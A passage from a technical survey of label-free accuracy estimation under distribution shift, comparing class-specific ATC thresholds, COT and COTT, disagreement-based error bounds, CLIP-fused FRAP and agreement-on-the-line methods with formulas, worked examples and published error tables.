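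Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) proposed using one threshold per class in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, presented at a medical imaging conference. They point out that a network trained on imbalanced data often mistakes rare classes for common ones but seldom does the reverse. Its predictions of rare classes therefore tend to be right more often than their confidence suggests, while its predictions of common classes are overconfident. With a single threshold, too many predictions of rare classes fall below it and too few predictions of common classes do.

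### Fitting the thresholds

Let $N_j$ be the number of validation examples that the model assigns to class $j$, and let $\alpha_j$ be the share of them that it gets right. Class-specific ATC applies the usual fitting rule to these examples alone:

$$t_j = \arg\min_{t} \left| \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\, \hat{y}_i = j} \mathbb{1}[s(f(x_i)) > t] - \alpha_j \right|.$$

It then compares each target example with the threshold of the class that the model predicts for it:

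$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[s(f(x_i)) > t_{\hat{y}_i}\right].$$

The method has to group examples by predicted class, because the true classes of the target examples are unknown. So $\alpha_j$ is the precision for class $j$, the share of predictions of $j$ that are right. It differs from recall (also called sensitivity), which is the share of true members of $j$ that the model predicts as $j$.

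With separate thresholds, only the order of the scores within each predicted class matters. If a model's confidences for one class are all too low, that class's threshold is lower too. Li and colleagues also fit a separate temperature for each class before setting the thresholds. These temperatures have no effect when there are only two classes, as is also the case with a single threshold.

### Tests on photographs and skin lesions

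In their 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Across 95 kinds of corruption, using one threshold per class reduced ATC's error from 4.6 to 2.8 points. For a classifier trained on HAM10000 and applied to six other collections of skin images, the error fell from 7.1 to 5.8 points. With only six collections, this difference was not statistically significant, though the abstract presents it as an 18% improvement.

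R² penalizes large misses more heavily than mean error does, and equals 1 for perfect estimates. On the six collections, it was 0.74 with one threshold and 0.73 with one per class. On artificially altered HAM10000 images, using one threshold per class reduced the mean error slightly, from 3.4 to 3.3 points, but R² fell from 0.37 to 0.20 because the worst misses were larger.

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a larger study together with MOVAL, a software package that implements the method. They trained classifiers on imbalanced ("long-tailed") versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested each on 95 kinds of corruption. They also trained a skin lesion classifier on HAM10000 and tested it on seven collections from other institutions, for a total of 197 shifts. Using one threshold per class reduced ATC's average error across these shifts and four confidence scores from 4.38 to 3.50 points.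 When temperature scaling was also applied, class thresholds reduced the error from 4.45 to 2.93 points.

The skin lesion task has little effect on these averages because 190 of the 197 shifts are CIFAR corruptions. The table shows the errors for each task separately, with confidence as the score.

| Task | One threshold | One per class | One threshold, with temperature scaling | One per class, with temperature scaling |
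|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Skin lesions | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Using one threshold per class helped in every row, and most on the skin lesions. The choice of score mattered about as much there. Energy, a score computed from the logits before softmax, had an error of 4.9 points with a single threshold and 5.1 with one per class. An ensemble that averages three versions of class-specific ATC, each with a different score, had the lowest error on skin lesions, at 3.9 points.

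In the CIFAR tests, only the training images were imbalanced. The validation and target images contained all classes equally. The gains therefore show that class thresholds correct some of the bias left by imbalanced training, but the tests didn't check whether the method works when classes that are rare in the validation data become common in the target.

### Beyond accuracy

Accuracy can be a poor measure when one class dominates. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is 99% accurate. Using a separate threshold for each class helps because it gives an accuracy estimate for each predicted class. With two classes, these estimates are enough to estimate the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

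Suppose B is the disease in the earlier example, and the model makes 500 predictions of each class on the target. ATC counts 60% of the B predictions as correct, which gives 300 detected cases. It counts 5% of the A predictions as wrong, which gives 25 missed cases. The estimated recall is therefore 300 out of 325, or 92%.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public collections and tested each classifier on the other two. To estimate a quantity other than accuracy, their single-threshold baseline fits the threshold to that quantity. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as healthy, and AUC is the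 probability that a random ill patient gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one.

| Quantity | One threshold | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Specificity | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Recall | 16.0 | 10.5 |
| Precision | 23.6 | 14.8 |
| AUC | 5.2 | 7.4 |

The accuracy result is good independent evidence for using one threshold per class, since it comes from a different group and from real shifts between hospitals. The precision estimates also improved, but an error of 15 points is still too large for deciding, for example, whether a positive result justifies a biopsy.

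Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Class thresholds halved ATC's error on CIFAR-10, from 17.1 to 8.5 points, but on skin lesions they only reduced it from 33.2 to 23.7. For recall on CIFAR-100, class thresholds increased the error from 14.3 to 15.6.

Class imbalance is extreme in segmentation, where a model classifies every pixel of a scan, for example as brain lesion or background, and nearly all pixels are background. Researchers therefore measure performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. In the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, using one threshold per class reduced ATC's error in estimating the Dice score for brain lesions from 30.4 to 1.6 points.

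In that comparison, the original ATC fitted its single threshold to accuracy over all pixels, whereas the 2026 version fitted its lesion threshold to the Dice score. The 2026 version doesn't adjust the background class, so with only lesion and background to tell apart, it also has one threshold. Its advantage must then come from fitting that threshold to the Dice score, the quantity being predicted.

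The 1.6 points also came from synthetic changes to the scans, such as rotation, blur and noise. In 2026, Li and colleagues trained a model on brain scans from one scanner and tested it on scans from 12 others. The new fit reduced the error from 40.5 to 28.8 points, which is still too large to be useful. For prostate scans from other institutions, the error fell from 5.2 to 2.7 points.

### Too few examples of rare classes

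Each class's threshold is set from fewer examples than a single threshold would be. In the two-class example, the model predicts B 100 times, so the measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points. With ten predictions of B, the standard error would be 15.5 points. This noise affects the overall estimate most when a class is rare in the validation data but common in the target data. With 100 validation predictions of B, it adds about 0.5 points of uncertainty if B makes up 10% of the target predictions, and 2.4 points if B makes up half.

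Real validation sets can be that small. HAM10000 contains 115 dermatofibromas, so a validation set with 30% of the images has about 35 of them.

Li and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping classes and giving each group one threshold. They set the threshold so that the number of predictions in the group that score above it equals the number of correct predictions in the group. By default, they group classes that the model predicts about equally often. Putting each class in its own group gives class-specific ATC, and putting all classes in one group gives the original method.

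They tested grouping on CIFAR-10 with the ensemble. With 3,000 validation images, the error in estimated accuracy was 2.8 points with one threshold per class and 2.9 with five groups of two classes. With 150 images, about 15 per class, the errors were 3.9 and 3.1. Sharing thresholds barely increased the error with many examples and reduced it with few. They recommend separate thresholds only when each class has at least tens of validation examples.

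Class thresholds can also increase ATC's error when there is plenty of data. Some training methods counteract imbalance by giving rare classes more weight or by requiring a wider margin for them. When Li and colleagues used the margin method on CIFAR-10, replacing a single threshold with class thresholds raised ATC's error from 4.5 to 6.4 points. With the weighting method, the error rose from 5.9 to 6.7. Two shared thresholds, one for the eight most often predicted classes and one for the other two, brought the errors back to 4.7 and 5.7, about the same as with a single threshold. There is therefore less reason to fit thresholds by class when the model's training already corrected for imbalance.

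Separate thresholds also make little difference when a shift affects all classes alike. Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to chest X-rays so that, in 80% of the training images, the bars appeared if the patient had fluid around the lungs and were absent otherwise. The bars are a spurious feature like the one in Theorem 3. As images where the bars did not match the diagnosis became more common in the test data, accuracy fell. ATC's estimates also fell but stayed too high, with one threshold or two. The theorem's guarantee did not hold for this network, and separate thresholds could not help much because the accuracy of positive and negative predictions fell similarly.

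### When the true proportions change

The two-class example assumed that accuracy within each predicted class stays the same. This is often false when the true class proportions change. If a disease becomes more common, a larger share of the patients the model classifies as healthy are actually ill.

We can use the counts in the example to see how large this effect can be. The validation data contain 895 true members of A, of which the model recognizes 855, and 105 true members of B, of which it recognizes 60. Suppose the two classes become equally common on the target through pure label shift. Suppose also that the class thresholds leave 20 confident errors and 20 unconfident successes among the validation predictions of A, and 15 of each among those of B.

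| Predicted class | Share of target predictions | True accuracy | Estimate with class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.2% | 69.0% | 81.2% |
| B | 30.8% | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| Both | 100% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

The overall estimate is only 2.1 points too high because two larger errors again offset each other. Class thresholds balance the two kinds of mistake within each predicted class, but ATC would need to balance them within each true class to be exact under every label shift. A single threshold can do this by chance. In this example, it does if 10 of the 15 predictions of A below the threshold are wrong and 35 of the 70 predictions of B below it are wrong. The original ATC would then estimate accuracy on this target exactly.

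Class thresholds can still work better in practice under such shifts. Li and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on corrupted images from only the two rarest classes, and class thresholds reduced ATC's error from 23.1 to 15.7 points. The remaining error is large partly because every prediction of the other eight classes is wrong on this target, but ATC still counts those above their thresholds as right.

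Flühmann and colleagues used X-ray data in which 38% of patients had fluid around the lungs, and drew test samples in which this share ranged from 5% to 95%. All the estimators became less accurate as the share moved away from 38%. Class thresholds gave better estimates of precision, which depends on how common the condition is, but the errors were still high. The single-threshold versions gave better estimates of recall and specificity, which stay constant under label shift.

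Users can at least compare how often the model predicts each class on the source and target data, which requires no labels. Li and colleagues advise manual review or some additional labeling when the estimated class proportions differ substantially from those in the validation data. Some other estimators explicitly correct for a change in class proportions. One of them, LEAP, was more accurate than ATC and DoC under label shift in the experiments of *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Dataset Shift* (2025), but no better than a naive baseline under covariate shift.

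## Confident errors on the target and attempts to correct for them

Comparing how often a model predicts each class on source and target can also reveal a failure that ATC misses. A model may be wrong on many target inputs while its scores stay as high as on the source, so ATC overestimates its accuracy. On some Nonliving-26 target sets, Lu and colleagues found that the classifier got nearly everything wrong while ATC estimated an error of about 10%.

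A better threshold can't correct for confident errors, because a right prediction and a wrong one that both have confidence 0.95 fall on the same side of every threshold. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried to correct the estimate with other information, such as the class proportions of the source data or the predictions of a second model.

### Pseudo-label shift as a warning sign

The classes that a model predicts on unlabeled data are called pseudo-labels. Let $\hat{p}_j$ be the share of target inputs that the model assigns to class $j$, and $p_j$ the share that truly belong to it. The pseudo-label shift, which is the lowest error rate these proportions allow, is

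$$1 - \sum_j \min(\hat{p}_j, p_j).$$

Suppose three classes are equally common on the target, but the model predicts them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The pseudo-label shift is 26.7%, the difference between how often the model predicts the first class (60%) and how often that class occurs (33.3%).

Lu and colleagues measured this quantity on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The errors of AC and two-model disagreement both rose strongly with the pseudo-label shift. They have no theory to explain this, but the pattern is useful because a large shift guarantees that the model's error rate is high, and it tends to occur when the model's confidences are least reliable.

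### Confidence Optimal Transport

COT, the estimator by Lu and colleagues, assumes that the target has the same class proportions as the source. It uses optimal transport to match the model's probability vectors on the target with class labels so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance between an input $x$ and label $j$ is the largest difference between any entry of $f(x)$ and the corresponding entry of the label, which is 1 for class $j$ and 0 for every other class. This distance equals $1 - f_j(x)$, because the other probabilities add up to that amount and none of them can exceed it. With two classes, if the model gives class A a probability of 0.95, the input is at distance 0.05 from label A and 0.95 from label B.

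AC matches every input with its predicted class, whereas COT must use labels in the source proportions:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{COT}} = \min_{\tilde{y}} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(1 - f_{\tilde{y}_i}(x_i)\right),$$

where the minimum is over all assignments $\tilde{y}$ that give each class its source share.

With two classes, sorting gives the best assignment. If half of the source examples belong to class A, COT sorts the target inputs by the model's probability of A and assigns A to the upper half and B to the lower half. This is like moving the model's decision boundary until the predicted proportions match those of the source.

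Now suppose the source classes are split 50/50, and the model assigns every target input to A with confidence 0.95. AC estimates an error of 5%. If ATC's threshold is below 0.95, ATC estimates 0%. COT has to match half of the inputs with B, so its estimate is

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 50\%.$$

| True classes on the target | True error | AC | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 50% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
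| All A | 0% | 5% | 0% | 50% |

If the target has kept the 50/50 split, COT is exactly right. If every input belongs to A, the model has made no mistakes and COT is 50 points off. The model's outputs are identical in the two cases, so the user can't distinguish them without knowing something about the target labels. In between, COT's estimate is closer than AC's as long as A makes up less than 72.5% of the target.

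The user doesn't need labels for individual inputs to make this distinction. A clinic may know from its records how common a disease is among its patients, even if nobody has labeled the new scans. It can then give COT those proportions instead of the source's.

### Thresholding the transport costs

COT can still underestimate the error when the class proportions are the same. Suppose again that the model assigns every input to A and that half of them belong to B, but its confidence is now close to 1 on half of the inputs and 0.51 on the others. COT matches the first half with A, at a distance of almost 0, and the second half with B, at a distance of 0.51. Its estimate is the average distance, 25.5%, which is about half of the true error. AC's estimate is 24.5%, so using the class proportions hardly helps here.

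Lu and colleagues observed that many target examples have costs near zero even when a model's accuracy is very low. These examples pull down the average. They therefore added a threshold, as ATC does for confidence, and called the result COTT. It has three steps:

1. Match the model's outputs on the source validation data with labels in the source proportions, which gives each example a cost.
2. Set a threshold $t$ so that the share of examples with a cost of at least $t$ equals the source error rate.
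3. Match the target outputs in the same way and report the share of costs that are at least $t$ as the target error.

ATC with confidence as its score follows the same procedure, except that it matches each example with its own predicted class. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.99 therefore has a cost of 0.01. In COTT, the same prediction may have a cost of 0.99 if the model has predicted that class too often and the matching assigns the example to a different class.

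In the example above, COTT counts every input with a cost of 0.51 as an error if the threshold is between the two costs. Its estimate is then 50%, which is correct.

With two classes, this follows from how COTT sets its threshold. An example has a cost above 0.5 only if its matched label differs from the model's prediction. The share of such examples is the gap between the predicted proportions and the source proportions. On the source, this gap is smaller than the error rate whenever the model misclassifies examples of both classes, so the threshold can't be above 0.5. COTT therefore counts all such examples on the target as errors. If the class proportions haven't changed, its estimate is at least the full pseudo-label shift, while COT's is only guaranteed to be at least half of it.

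### Gains and losses against ATC

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on 17 combinations of dataset and type of shift, using ResNets for images and DistilBERT for text. They applied temperature scaling first. The table gives the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for eight of these combinations, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

| Target data | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
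| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.15 | 5.41 | 3.33 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 8.57 | 15.11 | 5.94 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COTT had a lower error than ATC on 14 of the 17 combinations. The three exceptions were the new CIFAR-10 photographs, Amazon reviews and CivilComments. COT without a threshold beat ATC on only eight, so most of COTT's advantage comes from combining the class proportions with a threshold. (The published errors for new subtypes of Entity-13 and Living-17 are identical for every method except COTT, although their standard deviations differ. One set of figures is probably a copying mistake.)

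These tests favor methods that rely on unchanged class proportions. The source and target proportions were the same in 13 of the 17 combinations. The corruption benchmarks, for example, reuse the original test images and their labels. COTT beat ATC on 12 of these 13 combinations, but on only two of the other four, which come from *WILDS*. The class proportions change on CivilComments, and COTT overestimated the error there.

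Lu and colleagues also resampled the datasets whose class proportions had not changed, to create mild label shift. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, COTT's error rose from 1.70 to 4.00 points, while ATC's was 3.13. On new subtypes of Nonliving-26, COTT's error was still much lower than ATC's, at 8.71 points against 16.08. A small change in the true proportions matters less when the model's mistakes distort the predicted proportions by much more.

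COT also needs more target data than ATC. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, varied the number of target examples from 100 to 10,000. ATC's error barely changed. COT beat ATC with 1,000 or more examples but did badly with one or two per class, and it worked best with at least ten per class. In a small sample, the class proportions differ from the source's by chance, and COT counts the difference as error.

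With enough data, COT's average error across three networks in that paper was 1.8 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4.6 for ATC. The gap was largest for VGG11, an older type of network, where COT's error was 1.9 points and ATC's was 6.9. All the shifts were synthetic corruptions, so the true proportions were again unchanged.

The time needed to compute an exact matching grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Lu and colleagues split large target sets into batches of up to 10,000 and average the estimates. Each batch takes about ten seconds.

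### A critic that looks for possible errors

COT can't detect mistakes that leave the class proportions unchanged. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, a 2023 paper by Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg, who led the ATC paper, uses a second classifier, the critic, to estimate how high the model's error could be without relying on those proportions.

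If the critic can agree with the model on the source data while disagreeing with it on much of the target data, then the source data are consistent with a rule that makes many of the model's target predictions wrong. If no critic can do this, the model's target predictions are probably more reliable.

The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the model's internal features or its logits as input. Training it to agree is an ordinary classification problem, with the model's predictions as labels. For disagreement, Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new loss. If the model predicts class $y$ among $k$ classes and the critic's logits are $h_1, \dots, h_k$, the loss is

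$$\frac{1}{\log 2} \log\left(1 + \exp\left(h_y - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq y} h_j\right)\right).$$

The loss falls as the critic's logit for $y$ drops below the average of its other logits. It is at least 1 whenever the critic predicts $y$, so unlike some earlier losses, it can't become arbitrarily small while the critic still mostly agrees with the model.

Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the measured disagreement on the target minus the measured disagreement on the source. With $n$ labeled source examples and $m$ target examples, the bound is

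$$\mathrm{Err}_T \leq \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_S + \hat{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{(n + 4m)\log(1/\delta)}{2nm}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the model on 5% of source examples and 35% of target examples. The first two terms add up to 40%. With 5,000 examples from each distribution and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the bound says that target accuracy is at least 55%.

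The last term allows for sampling noise and can dominate when the target sample is small. Some BREEDS targets in the experiments had only 68 images, which makes this term at least 18 points.

The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling noise, this is equivalent to assuming that the bound is true. They state it in terms of a critic because users can then judge more easily when it is plausible. Earlier work suggests that a linear classifier on a network's features can often fit the true labels well even after a shift, which supports the assumption.

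### How often ATC was too optimistic

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound and four estimators on 11 image benchmarks, including BREEDS, Camelyon17, satellite photographs, and collections whose target images are sketches or paintings. They tested models trained only on source data and models trained with domain adaptation, which also uses unlabeled target data.

They reported results for two adaptation methods, DANN and CDAN, separately from the rest. Both are domain-adversarial, meaning they train the network so that its features cannot be used to tell whether an input comes from the source or the target. The other group combines models trained only on source data with models adapted by FixMatch or BN-adapt. The comparison is therefore between domain-adversarial models and all others, not between adapted and unadapted models.

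| Method | Mean absolute error, other models | Mean absolute error, domain-adversarial | Accuracy overestimated, other models | Accuracy overestimated, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 10.8 | 88% | 98% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 8.4 | 70% | 82% |
| COT | 6.9 | 8.1 | 74% | 82% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 19.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 9.4 | 1% | 25% |

ATC overestimated accuracy on 82% of the shifts for domain-adversarial models and on 70% for the other models. The overestimates averaged 10.0 points for domain-adversarial models and 8.4 points for the others. They also tended to grow as true accuracy fell, so ATC was least reliable for the models that users most need to avoid.

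COT was no safer than ATC here, despite its guarantee. The paper tested only the version without a threshold.

Domain-adversarial training can mislead all of these methods for the same reason. If it succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution on source and target. The scores then do too, so ATC predicts the source accuracy whatever the target accuracy is. The network could place target images of cats where it places source images of dogs, and the scores would not show it. Real training doesn't make the two distributions identical, but it pushes them closer together.

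The critic has the same weakness. Suppose we guess that an input comes from the target if the critic disagrees with the model, and from the source otherwise. If source and target are equally likely, this guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 40 points would make it right 70% of the time. Domain-adversarial training tries to make any such guess fail, so it also keeps the discrepancy small. This explains why the bound from logits failed on 25% of shifts for models trained this way but on only 1% for the others. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness from the assumption.

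Safer bounds are less precise. The bound from features never failed, but for the other models it was 28 points from the true error on average. A user relying on it would often reject a good model. The bound from logits was 15 points away. Removing the allowance for sampling noise reduced this to 8.3 points, but the result then overestimated accuracy on 24% of shifts, which made it an estimate rather than a bound.

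Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to make the existing estimators overestimate accuracy less often. They lowered the estimates by a constant or scaled them, choosing the adjustment that gave a desired rate of safe predictions on all but one dataset, then tested it on the remaining one. The adjusted estimators came fairly close to the desired rate but did not reach it, and their average errors were larger than that of the critic's bound. A fixed safety margin is hard to choose because the size of ATC's overestimate depends on the distribution shift.

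### A threshold on fused predictions

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) applies an ATC threshold to a score that combines the classifier's predictions with those of a large pretrained model. (This is a different group from the one that developed class-specific thresholds.) The pretrained model is CLIP or SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names.

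The method, called FRAP, first fits a temperature to the pretrained model's outputs so that its probabilities on the target resemble the classifier's as closely as possible. This step is necessary because CLIP's raw similarity scores give almost the same probability to every class. FRAP then averages the two models' probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model. The score for an input is

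$$s(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, r_j(x),$$

where $f$ contains the classifier's probabilities and $r$ the fused ones. FRAP then fits and applies a threshold as ATC does, with this score in place of confidence.

Suppose the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.95. If CLIP gives A a probability of 0.8, the FRAP score is 0.84. If CLIP instead gives B a probability of 0.8, the FRAP score is 0.60. ATC with confidence as its score would treat the two inputs identically, but a FRAP threshold of 0.7 would separate them.

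Li and colleagues tested ATC, COTT and FRAP on 18 combinations of dataset and shift, with several networks saved at different stages of training. The table gives mean absolute errors for some of these combinations, with negative entropy as ATC's score and CLIP as FRAP's second model. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| Target data | ATC | COTT | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 14.23 | 9.56 | 3.24 |
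| CIFAR-100, ordinary test set | 13.24 | 12.72 | 4.00 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 4.07 | 2.14 | 4.76 |
| Entity-30, familiar subtypes | 5.28 | 2.30 | 6.94 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 7.33 | 5.93 | 5.54 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 8.85 | 5.83 | 6.66 |
| Average of all 18 | 8.48 | 6.72 | 6.53 |
| Average without CIFAR | 6.63 | 5.22 | 6.91 |

FRAP had the lowest average error, but it beat ATC on only nine of the 18 combinations. Those nine included all four tasks with new subtypes, where confident errors are a known problem. On familiar subtypes with corrupted images, FRAP was less accurate than ATC on all four tasks.

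The CIFAR results give reason to doubt the averages. One of the "shifted" datasets is the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training data. Without a shift, ATC should be almost exact if its threshold comes from a few thousand suitable validation images, and DoC should also be accurate, but both were off by 13 points. One possible explanation is that the networks were trained on some of the validation images. Without the four CIFAR results, FRAP's average error is slightly higher than ATC's, and COTT is the most accurate of the three.

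The threshold mattered for FRAP too. Using the average score directly as the accuracy estimate raised the average error from 6.53 to 10.04 points. Replacing the predictions of FRAP's second model, CLIP, with random ones raised the error only to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's average.

A good second model may be enough without fusion. Li and colleagues also treated CLIP's predictions as the true labels and counted how often the classifier disagreed with them. On new subtypes of Nonliving-26, this estimate was off by only 0.85 points, compared with 6.66 for FRAP. CLIP's training data were much broader than the classifier's, so they may well have included yurts and mobile homes. But on satellite photographs, the same method was off by 41 points, compared with 3.4 for FRAP. To choose between the two methods, users would have to know how well the second model handles their data, and finding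 out normally requires labels.

### Radar and the fixed class proportions

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, from November 2026, shows how much the source proportions can help when they remain valid. It tested two estimators, POT and TPOT, which use the same formulas as COT and COTT, with the class proportions from the training stage as a fixed reference.

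The detectors classify short radar echoes as background or target. The data come from a radar on the Chinese coast at Yantai, which recorded buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in November 2022. The researchers also added echoes from a simulated target. Reflections from waves, known as sea clutter, changed with the weather, so a detector trained on data from one hour could fail on data from another.

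The researchers trained eight detectors, two for each of four sea states. They trained each detector on one of 71 recordings and tested it on the other 70, which gave 560 estimates per method. They grouped the estimates by the detector's true error rate, calculated the mean absolute error (MAE) within each group, and averaged the groups with equal weight. This gives rare but severe failures more weight than an ordinary MAE does, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the image tests.

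| Number of classes | AC | ATC | POT (same as COT) | TPOT (same as COTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 28.79 | 4.67 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 29.09 | 7.94 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.41 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

ATC did only slightly better than AC, and both severely underestimated the error when the detector performed badly. With two classes, the fixed proportions reduced the balanced error from 27 points to 4, and thresholding the costs reduced it to 2. AC's error grew with the pseudo-label shift, but POT's did not and was mostly below 10 points.

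This is the largest advantage over ATC among these studies, but it depends on the kind of shift. The paper assumes that the clutter changes while the proportions of targets and background stay about the same, which may not hold for a radar in use. Suppose half of the training echoes contained a ship, and the detector is then used over an empty sea. A perfect detector would label every echo as background, but POT would estimate its error at 50%.

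The paper also acknowledges that POT and TPOT, like COT, can miss mistakes that preserve the class proportions, such as confusing two equally common kinds of ship with each other.

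## Later comparisons with rival estimators, 2022 to 2026

ATC was hardly better than AC on the radar data, but it roughly halved AC's error on some image benchmarks. Since 2022, other groups have compared the two methods on many more models and datasets, usually while proposing a rival method, and their results vary just as widely. Much of the variation seems to depend on whether a model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy does.

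### A line through many models

*Accuracy on the Line* documented in 2021 that if one plots target accuracy against source accuracy for networks trained for the same task, the points tend to lie close to a straight line. One can use this line to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line relating source and target accuracy without target labels. They measured the agreement between pairs of networks, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer. When the networks' source and target accuracies lay on a line, their source and target agreements lay on nearly the same line.

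The fit uses the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. A user fits the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ to the agreements and then solves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S) + b.$$

On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreements gave $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. For a network with 95% source accuracy, these values give an estimate of 88.3%, while the line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

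A more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the target data, and solves for all the networks' accuracies together. It needs at least three networks. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most shifts and 50 published ImageNet networks for ImageNetV2. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for seven of their ten shifts, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

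| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.49 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 |
| Satellite photographs | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 |
| Wildlife photographs | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 |

ALine-D had a lower error than ATC on eight of the ten shifts. On the eight shifts where the agreements lay close to a line, their average errors were nearly equal, at 1.5 points for ALine-D and 1.9 for ATC. On the other two, tissue slides and wildlife photographs, the agreements did not form a line, and the averages were 5.2 points for ALine-D and 12.0 for ATC. AC had the lowest error on the wildlife photographs, at 4.5 points.

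Someone with several networks could also have used their agreements to identify two difficult datasets without target labels, which ATC can't do. A straight line accounted for only 23% of the variation in target agreement on the tissue slides and 42% on the wildlife photographs, compared with at least 97% on the six successful shifts for which the paper reports this figure. The same check would have warned ATC's users, since ATC's error was about 12 points on both of those datasets and below 5 points on all the others, but ten shifts are too few to rely on this.

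ATC needs only one network, which is its main practical advantage here. Baek and colleagues reduced the training their method requires by using copies of one network saved during training, which gave errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But Roschewitz and Glocker point out in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) that methods of this kind don't help a user who has only the finished model. These methods also don't work for every type of model. The lines for agreement and accuracy had different slopes for random forests, logistic regression and other models that are not neural networks.

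### Averaging and thresholding on the same images

The FRAP study by Li and colleagues includes another large comparison of ATC with AC. Over its 18 combinations of dataset and shift, the average error was 12.3 points for AC and 8.5 for ATC. ATC was more accurate on 13 of the 14 combinations left after excluding the four doubtful CIFAR results.

ATC improved on AC most on new subtypes in the BREEDS tasks, where AC's average error was 20.2 points and ATC's was 8.5. On satellite photographs from other years and regions, ATC had the lowest error of any method, 2.3 points, compared with 4.0 for AC and 8.8 for COTT. Baek and colleagues had also found ATC accurate on satellite photographs and ImageNetV2, so these results don't depend on one group's networks.

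Thresholding made the estimates worse on handwritten digits, which were the exception. When a small network trained on MNIST was tested on three other digit collections, AC was off by 2.0 points and ATC by 10.3. Adding a threshold to COT also raised its error, from 6.0 to 13.8. AC's small error means the network's mean confidence stayed close to its accuracy, so there was little overconfidence for a threshold to correct.

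FRAP was even more accurate on average, but it needs a second model. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP and using a fixed temperature reduced its average error from 6.5 to 5.7 points. Li and colleagues leave open how a user should choose the second model.

### High correlation and large errors

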